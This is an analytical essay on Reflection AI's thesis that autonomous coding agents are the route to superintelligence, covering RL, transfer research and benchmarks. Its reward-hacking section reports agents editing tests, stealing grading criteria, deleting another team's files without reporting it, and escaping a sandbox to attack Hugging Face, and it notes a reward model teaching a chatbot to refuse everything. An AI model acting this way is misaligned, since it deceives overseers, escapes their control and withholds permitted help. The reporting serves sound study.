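# Ioannis Antonoglou's argument that autonomous coding agents are the route to superintelligence

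## What does Antonoglou claim, and in whose words?

Ioannis Antonoglou is a Greek AI researcher who spent more than a decade at the AI laboratory DeepMind before co-founding Reflection AI, where he is president and chief technology officer. Reflection launched publicly on 7 March 2025 with $130 million from investors. It claimed that the way to reach superintelligence was to build agents that can program on their own, then extend what works to everything else people do on computers. The claim draws heavily on Antonoglou's earlier work, but much of its wording comes from his co-founder Misha Laskin, the company and its investors.

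### From Atari to Gemini

In AI research, an agent is a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal and observes the result of each. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Reinforcement learning (RL) adjusts those values by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a reward, a signal that measures how well it did, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely.

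In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *ReflectionAI founder Ioannis Antonoglou*, Antonoglou used Go to explain the simplest version of self-play training. The program plays a game against itself, and training then makes every move the winner made more likely and every move the loser made less likely. This method is crude because it counts a good move in a lost game as a bad one, but over enough games the errors average out and the program's play improves.

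Antonoglou joined DeepMind in late 2012 as employee number 25 and the sixth member of the research team, according to Endeavor Greece's *From AlphaGo to Autonomous Agents*. His first project there was Deep Q-Network (DQN), which learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. He then worked on AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016. His work on AlphaGo was largely engineering. According to Anthony Wing Kosner's *The Race to Unlock Superintelligence*, he wrote the low-level code that made its networks fast enough on graphics chips, then got them to run on Google's first custom AI chips, which were unreliable. AlphaZero followed, reaching superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi without learning from human games. MuZero, which Antonoglou co-led, did the same without being given the rules, and also played Atari games.

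The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 ended that line of work for him. ChatGPT is built on a large language model (LLM), a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. LLMs usually get further training to follow instructions, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of the model's answers supply the reward. Antonoglou led reinforcement learning from human feedback for Gemini, Google's LLM, and asked Laskin to lead the work on reward models, the networks that learn to predict those judgements. The two left to found Reflection in March 2024.

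Reflection's founders draw their argument largely from this career. The game-playing systems were superhuman and dependable, but each only in a narrow domain, while the language models could attempt almost anything but did much of it unreliably. The founders thought that applying RL to LLMs at scale would make these more general systems superhuman and dependable too.

### The post of March 2025

Reflection AI published its thesis on launch day in *A Path to Superintelligence* (2025), a short post signed "Reflection Team". The team think of superintelligence as "an autonomous system that will do most cognitive work on a computer", and say it would also discover better ways of doing that work. Their model for this kind of discovery is move 37, which AlphaGo played in its second game against Lee. Antonoglou has recalled that the developers at first thought the move was an error. It turned out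 to be a brilliant move that Go players had not considered.

The first half of that definition sets a lower bar than the word "superintelligence" suggests, because a system that did most office work to a decent human standard would meet it without outthinking anyone. The requirement for discovery is much harder to meet. "Most" is also vague because it could refer to tasks, hours or wages, and the team offer no test beyond saying that real-world evaluations matter more than any others.

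The post's central sentence is "We believe that solving autonomous coding will enable superintelligence more broadly." An autonomous coding agent takes a software task from description to tested code without a person directing each step. The plan is to build a superintelligent coding system first, then "use this blueprint to expand to all other categories of computer-based work".

The reasoning in between moves from a claim about methods to a claim about abilities. The team first say that whatever breakthroughs produce a fully autonomous coder, such as better reasoning, should work again on other jobs. In the next sentence they say that abilities "seamlessly transfer" from software to other tasks. A blueprint is a method, so the plan strictly needs only the first claim. But if only methods carry over, somebody still has to find practice tasks and a reward that measures success for each new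 kind of work. Coding would then be a sensible first project, but it would be a gateway to the rest only if the abilities carried over too. On launch day, SiliconANGLE's *Superintelligence startup Reflection AI launches with $130M in funding* (2025) took the cautious reading, that the company expected to repurpose the technical building blocks of its programming tool.

In the post, the team argue that coding ability carries over to other work. They also list "iterative self-improvement" among the breakthroughs that a coding system needs, but they never develop the idea that agents that program well could write better AI, which would program better still.

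The first products were to be far more modest than the thesis. Sequoia Capital, an investor, described the early agents in its launch statement, *Partnering with Reflection*, as "not all-encompassing software engineers". They would do jobs that engineering teams put off, such as reorganising old code, generating tests and finding security holes.

### Antonoglou's own definition

In early 2026 Ksenia Se of Turing Post asked Antonoglou to define artificial general intelligence (AGI) "and superintelligence, for that matter". He gave one definition for both, describing AGI as an agent that works with software on a computer and "can really do what a human can do". He compared it to a productivity tool and said that building it would take better engineering and better combinations of existing methods, but not a massive scientific breakthrough.

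Like the company's post, Antonoglou describes an agent that works through a computer, but he leaves out move 37. His agent only has to match people, not find things they missed. His version is therefore easier to defend, and Reflection could reach AGI as he describes it without reaching superintelligence as the company describes it. But he still connects RL to superintelligence. Speaking to Kosner for a profile that refers to events of June 2026, he described RL as a model doing more of what it gets right and less of what it gets wrong, and said that this simple mechanism, "if scaled correctly, gives rise to superintelligent behavior".

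### Who said what

As a co-founder, Antonoglou presumably agreed with the March 2025 post, but its wording may not be his. The post refers to him in the third person, as "our co-founder Ioannis". He speaks at length in his own words in the two interviews.

Metacast's *ReflectionAI Founder Ioannis Antonoglou* (2025) dates the first interview to 28 January 2025, a little over five weeks before the launch. It was a friendly interview. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-DeepMind Researchers’ New Startup Aims for Superintelligence* (2025) reported that Sequoia had co-led Reflection's $25 million seed round, and Stephanie Zhan, one of the two interviewers, later co-wrote Sequoia's launch statement. Kosner also works for Sequoia, as its editorial director. Se pressed harder, and wrote of leaving the conversation "more skeptical than I expected". Turing Post edited and condensed the transcript of Se's interview,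 so its exact wording deserves a little less weight.

The boldest statements about coding come from people other than Antonoglou. Summify's *Solve coding, solve AGI* condenses a launch interview with Laskin of the same title. Laskin called Reflection's project "the root node problem of our lifetime". Lightspeed Venture Partners, which co-led the next funding round, wrote that Reflection would solve autonomous coding and so "unlock the path to superintelligence". Sequoia more cautiously called autonomous coding "a crucial step toward superintelligence", which allows for other steps.

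Se read Lightspeed's sentence aloud to Antonoglou and asked what the past year had forced him to rethink about autonomous coding. He neither defended the sentence nor withdrew it. He talked about RL and said the lack of a strong Western open model to apply it to had led Reflection to build its own general model. Earlier in the conversation, he had recalled that investors believed in Reflection because RL would unlock the next capabilities and open models were the future. He did not mention coding as a reason, and the March 2025 post does not mention open models, so Reflection's later work may have coloured his memory of the pitch. Antonoglou consistently expresses belief in RL, but the claim that coding leads to superintelligence comes mainly from the company.

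### The four premises

Neither founder lays the argument out step by step in these sources. Put together from what they and their colleagues have said, it needs four premises:

1. RL can turn computing power into skill.
2. Software suits RL.
3. The skills that an agent gains on software carry over to other computer work.
4. Agents can become reliable enough to work alone.

Antonoglou has argued the first point most fully. LLMs learn from human writing, and the supply of good writing is finite. In January 2025 he thought text would last at least another year, with images and other material adding perhaps a year more. RL gets round the shortage because the agent generates its own experience. He told Sequoia Capital that if you pose the problem in the right way, "you can literally effectively exchange compute for intelligence". His evidence was AlphaZero, which learned by playing itself and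 always became a better player with bigger networks and more games.

Much depends on how the problem is posed. In Go, the rules provide a perfect simulator and an undisputed winner. Antonoglou accepted that LLMs had nothing equivalent yet, and that models which simply train on their own output tend to get worse. He said LLMs had yet to have their "AlphaZero moment", when more computing power would translate directly into intelligence without human intervention, and predicted that it would come within five years. A year later he told Turing Post that events had vindicated the bet, pointing to the spread of models that labs train with RL to reason, write code and use tools. His co-founder Laskin goes further, and told Kosner that RL has "basically no ceiling that we know of".

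Antonoglou's argument about software is broader than the premise that coding agents are the route to superintelligence. He expects "digital AGI", meaning general AI that works through computers, well before robots of similar ability, because developers control the digital environment, which he describes as messy but "still contained". This is a reason to start with computers, but it applies to web browsers and spreadsheets as much as to programming languages.

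Laskin makes most of the case for code in particular. According to Summify's account of the launch interview, he thought that code comes naturally to LLMs because they learn from text, whereas moving a mouse around a screen does not. Laskin also told Kosner that RL "works like magic" when the reward is clear, as it is in a game with a winner. When Se mentioned that the Chinese lab MiniMax liked coding for its immediate feedback, Antonoglou agreed that coding was "an extremely important vertical" and went back to explaining why Reflection's model was general.

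The second premise makes the third harder to support. If software suits RL because success there is easy to check, then the rest of office work lacks the feature that makes software suitable. A strategy memo, for example, has no tests to pass or fail as a program does. The more the argument relies on clear rewards, the less obvious it is that what an agent learns from them will help where rewards are vague.

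In the March 2025 post the team assert the third premise without giving evidence for it. Antonoglou's closest statement of it in his own words is a remark to Se that the capabilities of agents "in many ways mean coding, tool use, agentic reasoning", followed by "Those all fit within coding." This is a different idea. If an agent operates a computer largely by writing and running code, then much computer work is already programming, and coding skills need to generalize less to cover it. But he said this in passing, while insisting that the model under construction was not just a coding model. Reflection has not always given coding a special place, either. Sequoia Capital's summary of Laskin's podcast interview, *Reflection AI’s Misha Laskin on the AlphaGo Moment for LLMs*, lists coding beside web browsing and operating systems as one of several constrained environments to begin with.

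In January 2025, Antonoglou acknowledged that LLM-based agents were unreliable: "Sometimes they get it, sometimes they don't." He said an impressive demonstration might work once in two attempts, or once in ten. He contrasted this with AlphaGo Master, a later version of AlphaGo, which won all 60 of its online matches. He proposed building agents that notice and correct their own mistakes, plan better, and are better at learning new tasks from a few examples. He expected agents to take one to three years to pass 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a test in which models try to fix real faults in existing software, and three to five years to reach 90 per cent, because those scores would need reliable agents.

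By early 2026 he was describing the problem in terms of length, telling Se that the most important question in RL was how to let an agent take many more steps and still learn effectively from them. The difficulty is credit assignment, working out which steps in a long attempt caused its success or failure. The Go method of crediting every move in a won game works when games are short and the program can play millions of them. An agent that spends a day on a software project makes many decisions but may be judged only once, at the end, and each attempt is expensive. Antonoglou called this an unsolved problem and encouraged young researchers to work on it. If it stays unsolved, the result would be a very capable assistant that still needs human supervision, even if the other three premises hold.

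## Why would software be the first work that agents do better than people?

Antonoglou's confidence in RL comes from AlphaZero, which became superhuman by playing against itself. Software suits similar practice better than other office work does, because an agent can write a program, run it and see whether it works. The comparison is imperfect because passing a set of tests is a less certain kind of success than winning a game.

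### How AlphaZero taught itself

In his interview with Sequoia Capital, Antonoglou described AlphaZero as a policy network and a value network combined with search. For a given position, the policy network proposes promising moves, and the value network estimates the chance of winning. The program plays better by looking ahead than by simply choosing the policy network's top-ranked move. It considers its own promising moves, then the opponent's best replies, and so on, and uses the value network to judge the positions it reaches. There are too many lines of play to follow them all, so a method called Monte Carlo tree search selects the ones worth exploring.

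AlphaZero's training relies on the fact that a policy plays better with search than without it. The program plays against itself using search, then trains its policy network to imitate the moves that search found. The policy can then choose moves without search that it previously needed search to find, and searching with this stronger policy finds even better moves. AlphaZero began with random settings and repeated this cycle until it was superhuman. Because it never imitated human games, its ability wasn't limited by human skill.

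Antonoglou also learned from AlphaGo's one defeat by Lee. In the fourth game, AlphaGo wrongly evaluated Lee's move 78 as a mistake, calculated that it was winning and replied badly. The team later built a benchmark of such blind spots and tried several ways of removing them. By Antonoglou's account, extending the existing approach worked best, with a bigger network, more self-play and eventually AlphaZero's better algorithm. That helps to explain his faith in scale, although he gained it in a game whose rules always determine who won.

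### Why LLMs need their own experience

Antonoglou wants a similar loop for LLMs because they will run out of human writing to train on. He told Sequoia Capital that the field would hit this "data wall" without anyone realising, because new methods would already be in place.

Antonoglou also worried that existing text contains too little detailed reasoning, because people publish many conclusions but seldom write out how they reached them. LLMs have learned some reasoning from the examples available, but he thought that improving it further would take practice and feedback. Agents also need to act and learn from their own mistakes, which they cannot do from text alone.

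LLMs tend to get worse when they train on their own output, but AlphaZero improved because search made its training games better than the policy's unaided play, and the rules of the game determined each result. An LLM could do the equivalent by attempting a task several times and training on the better attempts. Antonoglou suggested that a reward model, or the LLM's own feedback, could pick them out. The method depends on this selection, because a model learns nothing by imitating a random sample of its own attempts.

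### What software offers

Antonoglou starts with computers because developers control the digital environment, and that control suits learning by trial and error. Developers can give an agent a copy of a software project, let it break things, then delete the copy and start again, while thousands of other copies run. A robot, by contrast, learns at the speed of the physical world, and its mistakes can damage it.

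Antonoglou's colleagues make the case for code in particular. In *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Coding*, a conference talk given while she worked at Reflection, Aakanksha Chowdhery (2025) argued from the fact that code can be tested. She described an experiment in which an open model attempted software problems repeatedly, and the more attempts it made, the more problems it solved at least once. These successes are useful only if they can be told apart from the failures. For code, a unit test, a small program that checks whether another program gives the expected result, can often do this automatically. Without such a check, the usual substitute is to take the model's most common answer, which Chowdhery said gains much less.

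Repeated sampling is also slow, and she asked "who has time to sample ten thousand times" to get one correct solution. She proposed moving the effort into training, so that RL turns a rare success into a common one. She concluded that being able to verify code gives "tremendous advantage in terms of building superintelligence on top of autonomous coding".

In a 2024 interview with Sequoia Capital, Laskin explained that RL can't improve an agent that never completes its task, because the algorithm has no good behaviour to reinforce. LLMs start with some ability at coding because code is text and they have read a great deal of it. The coding agents of the time solved about 13 per cent of the problems on SWE-bench, which Laskin thought was enough to build on. By contrast, he thought that teaching LLMs to click through graphical programs would require collecting a lot of noisy data, according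 to Summify's account of his launch interview.

Software still differs from Go in ways that make the loop harder to run. AlphaZero had a perfect simulator. Chowdhery acknowledged that an agent working in the real world does not fully know how the system around it will behave. The data it collects will be incomplete, and it can explore only a tiny part of what might happen.

Coding also has no opponent. In self-play, the opponent improves at the same rate as the program, so winning never becomes easy. A set of tests doesn't get harder, so once every attempt passes, the agent has nothing more to learn from that task and somebody has to find a harder one. The reasons Laskin and Chowdhery give therefore better explain why agents might learn to write software early than why they would surpass people at it.

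The exception is programming work with an open-ended score, such as making a program run faster, where any further speedup can be timed and rewarded. The AlphaZero analogy should hold first for this kind of work, if it holds anywhere in software. Laskin's idea of a move 37 for code is an example. According to Summify, he imagined an unexpected optimisation of a neural network's design, or of the low-level code that runs it.

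### A bug fix, as an illustration

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent fixes a certain bug in 20 per cent of its attempts. The chance that eight independent attempts all fail is 0.8 to the eighth power, or about 17 per cent, so at least one succeeds about 83 per cent of the time. The developers run the tests on all eight, keep the attempts that pass and train the agent to imitate them. The agent should then fix similar bugs more often. Repeated attempts play the role that search played in Go, and the tests determine which attempts succeed, as the rules of Go determine who wins.

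Now suppose that 5 per cent of wrong fixes also pass the tests. Out of 100 attempts, 20 are right and pass, and 4 of the 80 wrong ones pass too. One in six of the 24 passing attempts is therefore wrong, and training makes these wrong fixes more likely along with the right ones. If the agent learned to imitate its passing attempts perfectly, it would score 100 per cent on the tests, but one in six of its fixes would still be wrong. More training against the same tests would not help, because the wrong fixes that pass earn the same reward as the right ones.

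The problem is worse for harder bugs, so the training data is least reliable where the agent has the most to learn. If the agent finds a real fix in only 2 per cent of attempts and the tests still pass wrong fixes at the same rate, about 7 attempts in 100 pass, and about 5 of those 7 are wrong.

### Reward hacking

In that illustration, the wrong fixes pass by luck. A capable agent can also pass without fixing anything, for example by writing the expected answers into its program or editing the tests. This is called reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task it is supposed to measure. Researchers often call it cheating, although the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses that word without necessarily implying that the model intends to deceive.

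Laskin described the problem in the 2024 Sequoia Capital interview, months before Reflection's launch. He said that an agent "quickly gets smart enough" to find and exploit holes in a reward model. His example was a chatbot that is meant to decline certain sensitive questions. If the developers' data contains examples of good refusals but none of good answers to sensitive questions, the reward model may learn that refusing is always good. The chatbot can then learn to refuse everything.

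Chowdhery presented tests as a way around this weakness in neural reward models, and running a program is harder to fool than a neural network's rating of it. But Laskin used a coding task to show how hard it is to find a true measure of success, saying of the code that "it could pass some unit tests, but it can still be wrong". Software therefore has a less clear reward than a board game like Go, though a clearer one than most office work.

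With an exact reward, more training removes mistakes, but with a flawed one it can also teach the agent to exploit the flaws better. AlphaGo's blind spots shrank with more training because the result of each game was always correct. Laskin pointed to an OpenAI paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which found that models exploited imperfect reward models at every size and with every algorithm the researchers tried.

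Better tests help, but hiding some of them from the agents is not enough to solve the problem. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) built a set of programming tasks that made cheating easy and compared ways of catching it. Hidden tests improved detection only minimally. An LLM that reviewed the agents' work was highly effective in unambiguous cases, but using it as the reward would bring back the kind of neural judge that Chowdhery hoped to avoid.

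The AI safety company Gray Swan published a broad comparison of current agents on 1 December 2026. The reward-hacking test in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent that had to free space in a shared file store deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

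| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The four open-weight models in the test, the type that Reflection now builds, cheated in 16.6 to 44.1 per cent of runs. The test's exact figures are uncertain. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, is 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers.

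The gap between the best and worst models is far too wide for that uncertainty to explain. This is fairly good news for Antonoglou's argument because it suggests that training capable agents does not inevitably make them cheat heavily. But the test measures how finished models behave, not how many wrong solutions their developers had to weed out during training or how much effort that took.

Cheating also depends on what an agent believes will count as success. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models. When the agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. That rule closely resembles the one in the bug-fix illustration. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research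 Institute, reports a finding by the evaluation group METR that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of its attempts at tasks from an early version of MirrorCode, a programming benchmark. Its methods included elaborate attempts to steal the grading criteria from the testing software.

Reward hacking can even undermine the containment that made computers an attractive place to start. Faisal recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their offline environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. The digital world that Antonoglou calls "still contained" depends on developers to keep it that way, which gets harder as agents get better at software.

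### How the forecasts have fared

Antonoglou's most precise predictions were that agents would score 50 per cent on SWE-bench in one to three years and 90 per cent in three to five. The interview came out in January 2025, but he probably made the predictions in 2024, because he looked back over "the past 12 years" since starting in AI research in 2012, named GPT-4 as the latest big advance, and talked about Q*, the rumoured name of an OpenAI project on reasoning. According to Laskin's 2024 interview, the best agents were still scoring in the teens, so predicting 50 per cent within three years was fairly ambitious.

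Neither Antonoglou nor the interviewer specified which version of SWE-bench they meant. The original is a large set of real software problems, and SWE-bench Verified is a smaller set that people checked for quality. Most later headline scores are for Verified, and on that version both forecasts were too cautious. OpenAI announced 71.7 per cent for its o3 model in December 2024, before the interview was out. By mid-2025 Chowdhery put the best scores at "roughly somewhere around eighty percent already". Antonoglou had allowed at least three years, but Anthropic reported more than 90 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, about 15 months after the interview appeared.

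These scores probably overstate how well the models fix software. OpenAI later audited a sample of problems from Verified and found flawed tests in more than half of them. A flawed test can reject a right fix as well as accept a wrong one, so some of the errors may lower scores, and the sample may not represent the whole benchmark. Copying inflates scores more directly. SWE-bench uses faults that programmers have already repaired, and an agent can sometimes find the repair. The coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 had a reported score of 81.4 per cent, but it got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by looking up the real fix in the project's history. Antonoglou had thought that agents would need to be reliable to reach such scores. The scores arrived early, but they are weak evidence that agents have become reliable.

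His other forecasts are harder to check. He expected "amazing progress" within a couple of years in models' ability to learn new tasks from a few examples, which is too vague to be proved wrong. He also predicted that the field would hit the data wall without noticing, which is hard to confirm because the field would not know it had happened. However, developers have since adopted RL widely, as he expected.

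The forecast is that the "AlphaZero moment", when more computing power would make LLMs more intelligent without human help, will come by January 2030. Part of this has already happened. Chowdhery showed results in which the accuracy of OpenAI's o1 model on competition mathematics rose with the computing power spent on RL. But those problems have known answers. AlphaZero needed nothing from people beyond the rules, while an agent that learns from software still needs a supply of new tasks and tests that it cannot cheat. The forecast will be correct if, by that date, agents can produce both for themselves and keep improving.

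## Would mastering code lead to mastery of other work?

Even if software is the best place to train an agent, Reflection's plan also depends on transfer, which means that training on one kind of task improves performance on another. In the March 2025 post, the team held that once a system could plan, write and refine complex software, similar abilities would carry over "seamlessly" to other computer work. Researchers have since found some transfer, but it is much patchier than the team predicted.

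### What might carry over

The claim could be that skills carry over, so an agent that has learned to plan a change to a large program, check the result and fix its own mistakes would also be better at preparing a budget, without having practised on one. It could also be that the training method carries over, so developers who can train a coding agent could train an accounting agent the same way, with new tasks and a new reward. Or coding agents might speed up AI research by writing training code and running experiments, which would improve AI for every kind of work.

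Only the claim about skills predicts that a model trained purely on software will get better at legal questions. The AI research route requires neither kind of transfer, because the coding agent only has to help build a system that can do legal work.

Reflection AI's post mostly supports the claim about skills. The team wrote that the transfer of abilities would be "accelerating progress toward general superintelligence", so they expected the speed-up to come from transfer rather than automated research. The "blueprint" in their two-step plan fits the claim about method. According to Sequoia Capital's summary of his interview, Laskin had earlier aimed to find general recipes that do not rely on task-specific tricks, which also fits that claim.

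### Training on code, testing on something else

Researchers can test the claim about skills by training a model on code and then giving it other work. The results are mixed even within programming. In *Parallel-SFT* (2026), RL on one programming language brought limited gains in another and sometimes made the model worse at it. *Hybrid-Gym* (2026) reports that training an agent to write short programs did little to improve its ability to fix faults in a whole project. Training it to write documentation for real projects helped more, although that comparison used only 50 easy problems.

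Longer and more realistic tasks seem to work better. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a large Chinese coding model, on 1,700 expert-written tasks. Its scores rose on all six outside benchmarks they tried. On DeepSWE, which involves adding features to existing projects, its score rose from 31.0 to 43.4 per cent. It completed five of the 20 very large jobs in SWE-Marathon, up from one before the training.

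Most of the original model's failures on DeepSWE were near misses, and the typical failed attempt passed 86 per cent of the tests for the new feature. On the tasks that only the trained model solved, it implemented the whole specification and tested its work against the request, whereas the original had tested only the cases its own code already handled. Mehta and colleagues concluded that "a way of finishing work" had carried over. That would be valuable in any office, but we don't yet know whether it carries over to other jobs, because all six benchmarks consist of coding or command-line work.

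In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested transfer across a wider range of fields. They used RL to train three copies of one small model on 40,000 problems each. One copy was trained on mathematics, one on code, and one on less structured questions from other fields that call for knowledge and judgement. Training on code improved performance in mathematics, and vice versa, but neither improved performance on legal, financial or medical questions. Training on the third set of questions brought some improvement in both mathematics and code.

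Hu and colleagues also compared 18 published models with their versions from before RL training. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 points on the kinds of task a model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points on other kinds. One coding model gained 30 points on code and lost 23 on other tasks.

Some of these losses may be superficial. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) compared RL on code for two versions of the same model. The version that had already learned to follow instructions improved on most other tasks. The base model, an LLM before the later training that makes it an assistant or agent, got worse on most of them. This was partly because the base model formatted its answers inconsistently after training on rigidly structured code, so the scoring program sometimes failed to find correct ones.

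The experiments of Hu and colleagues also provide less evidence about agents than about models that answer a question in one go. The model they trained had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable values in its network, while Reflection's latest model has 501 billion.

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, did study agents, training a model in one of four simulated environments at a time and testing it in the other three. As the model's score rose in the environment it was trained in, its scores in the others could fall. Surface resemblance between environments mattered little. Training on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, prepared the model for a simulated science laboratory better than training in a household simulator did, although the household tasks look much more like the laboratory ones. Training transferred best from environments that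 tended to make the agent sift through a lot of information and plan many steps ahead. Large software projects require both, which is mildly encouraging for Reflection, but none of the four environments involved programming.

The most awkward result for a coding-first plan is that training on office work improved a model's coding. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 363 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research, but no software engineering. Its score on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark than SWE-bench, rose from 20.5 to 26.3 per cent. The model also became nearly twice as likely to run a formal test of its code. Ritchie and colleagues think that long tasks teach an agent to keep track of its goals and check its work, though they call the causal link a hypothesis. They work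 for Surge AI, which sells training data, so they have an interest in the result.

If they are right, skills do carry over, but coding is not a special source of them. Coding could still be the easiest place to learn them, because its tests make practice simple to score. That would be a good practical reason to start with software, but it is a much weaker claim than that mastering software leads to mastering everything else.

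Reflection has some evidence of its own from training Beam, the model it released in October 2026. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the team trained the model only on mathematics, science and competitive programming for one stretch of the RL run, then only on software engineering for the next. The model did not practise web searching until 83 per cent of the way through the run, but its score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, rose from 50.1 to 57.9 between the 27 and 83 per cent marks.

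This transfer occurred in a large modern agent, so it is more relevant to Reflection's thesis than any result from a model of 1.5 billion parameters. The result does not show that coding caused the transfer, because the model also trained on mathematics and science, and the team report no matching run without the code. Before RL, the model had also imitated example solutions from every training domain, including web search, so RL may have improved a skill it already had. Its software-engineering scores only held steady while it trained on mathematics, science and competitive programming.

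### Work that has no tests

Nearly all of these experiments measure transfer with questions or tasks that can be marked right or wrong, unlike much office work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, but in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. If RL mainly improves performance on tasks that developers can check, better coding agents could widen that gap.

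Reflection's training data shows how such a gap can arise. The team rewrote questions from online science forums that asked for a proof or an explanation so that each had a short, easily marked answer. They also dropped mathematics problems that asked for a proof or a written explanation. Many jobs require a lot of clear explanation, which this part of the training left out.

Reports, spreadsheets and presentations needed another kind of reward because there is "usually no simple unit test" for them, so the team used an LLM as a judge. It opened the finished files, checked the calculations and sources, and scored the work against a weighted list of criteria. Before training, the team also had other models attack the tasks. Some could see the marking criteria and looked for ways to earn credit without doing the job. A second judge assessed whether the document served its purpose, without using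 the criteria, and the team treated a task as suspect when the two judges' assessments conflicted.

So developers can build a reward for open-ended work, but it takes more resources and they can trust it less. The contrast with software is smaller than it appears, because the Beam team did not fully trust their software tests either. They had a judge look for cheating in solutions that passed, and they kept updating its instructions during the run as the model found new ways to cheat.

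Not all office work is open-ended, either. Ritchie and colleagues scored every one of their office tasks with a program that checked the final state of the files and services. Such a program can check, for example, whether a meeting is in the right calendar at the right time. The difficulty is greatest where competent people disagree about what counts as good work, and better programming does not obviously help with that.

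Success in mathematics might seem to answer the objection, because it shows ability well beyond software. Beam is a general model, and according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* it scored 97.7 per cent on problems from the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a demanding competition for school students.

But every problem in that competition has a single whole number as its answer, so the result belongs on the same side of the chasm as code. It also doesn't show what coding contributed, because Beam practised both mathematics and code during RL. To credit coding, researchers would need to compare Beam with an otherwise identical model that had never trained on code. Even if that model did worse, this would only be evidence of transfer between code and mathematics, which Hu and colleagues had already found. They found no transfer to law or finance.

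### From Asimov to Beam

Reflection's first product, Asimov, launched in July 2025, mainly answered engineers' questions about their existing software rather than writing code. According to Reflection AI's *Introducing Asimov*, engineering teams spend up to 70 per cent of their time understanding and designing code and 10 per cent writing it. Asimov read a company's code, design documents and chat history, and engineers could tell it to remember things that nobody had written down. Several small agents searched this material, and a larger one combined what they found into an answer. The launch version ran on other companies' models, according to the AI Engineer conference's page for Chowdhery's talk *RL for Autonomous Coding*.

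The team presented this as a step towards superintelligence because they believed that understanding code had to come before generating it. But searching through documents and old conversations to learn why somebody made a decision is closer to office research than to programming. It also has no unit test, so Reflection was already working without automatic checks on a problem within software engineering. To evaluate Asimov, the company asked maintainers of large open-source projects to compare answers without knowing which product had written them, and they preferred Asimov's 60 to 80 per cent of the time.

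In October 2025 Reflection raised more than $2 billion, largely to pay for the computing power to train its own base models. Antonoglou told Turing Post in early 2026 that RL at the frontier has to start from a powerful base model, and that the West had no open one Reflection could use because Meta's Llama 4 had ended up "not being a particularly strong model". When Se asked whether the company was still focusing on autonomous coding, he replied, "It's a general agent model."

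These reasons concern which models were available, not whether skill at coding transfers to other work. Antonoglou did not say whether coding agents had generalised. He did say that they were still held back because they lacked some of the context that a company's engineers have, a problem Asimov was meant to solve. Practice on public code cannot supply this context, because it is particular to one organisation. An agent doing a firm's accounts would presumably face the same obstacle, however well it could program.

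Lightspeed, an investor in Reflection, also changed its description of the company when it rewrote its launch post in August 2026. In the post, now called *Open Intelligence for Everyone* (2025), a sentence that used to be about solving autonomous coding to reach superintelligence now describes "a family of open-weight models", whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In an editor's note, Lightspeed attributes the change to Reflection's "expanded mission".

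Reflection announced Beam on 5 October 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2*). On 16 October it released the weights and recipes for adapting the model (Deutscher, 2026, *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*). Beam uses only about 23 billion of its 501 billion parameters at a time, which makes it cheaper to run. Its main reinforcement learning run lasted four weeks on 10,500 Nvidia chips and produced more than 100 million attempts at tasks.

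The technical report compares Beam with other open-weight models. In the table below, DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench test software engineering and command-line work. AutomationBench tests business workflows that run across several applications, and MCP-Atlas tests the use of software tools. All scores are percentages.

| Model | DeepSWE v1.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | AutomationBench | MCP-Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
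| Beam | 43.3 | 80.1 | 39.3 | 80.8 |
| GLM 5.2 | 44.0 | 81.0 | 26.2 | 77.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 51.0 | 86.6 | 39.8 | 84.5 |
| GLM 5.3 | 61.0 | 88.2 | 48.2 | 84.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 68.0 | 88.3 | 46.7 | 82.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 74.2 | 90.6 | 54.8 | not reported |

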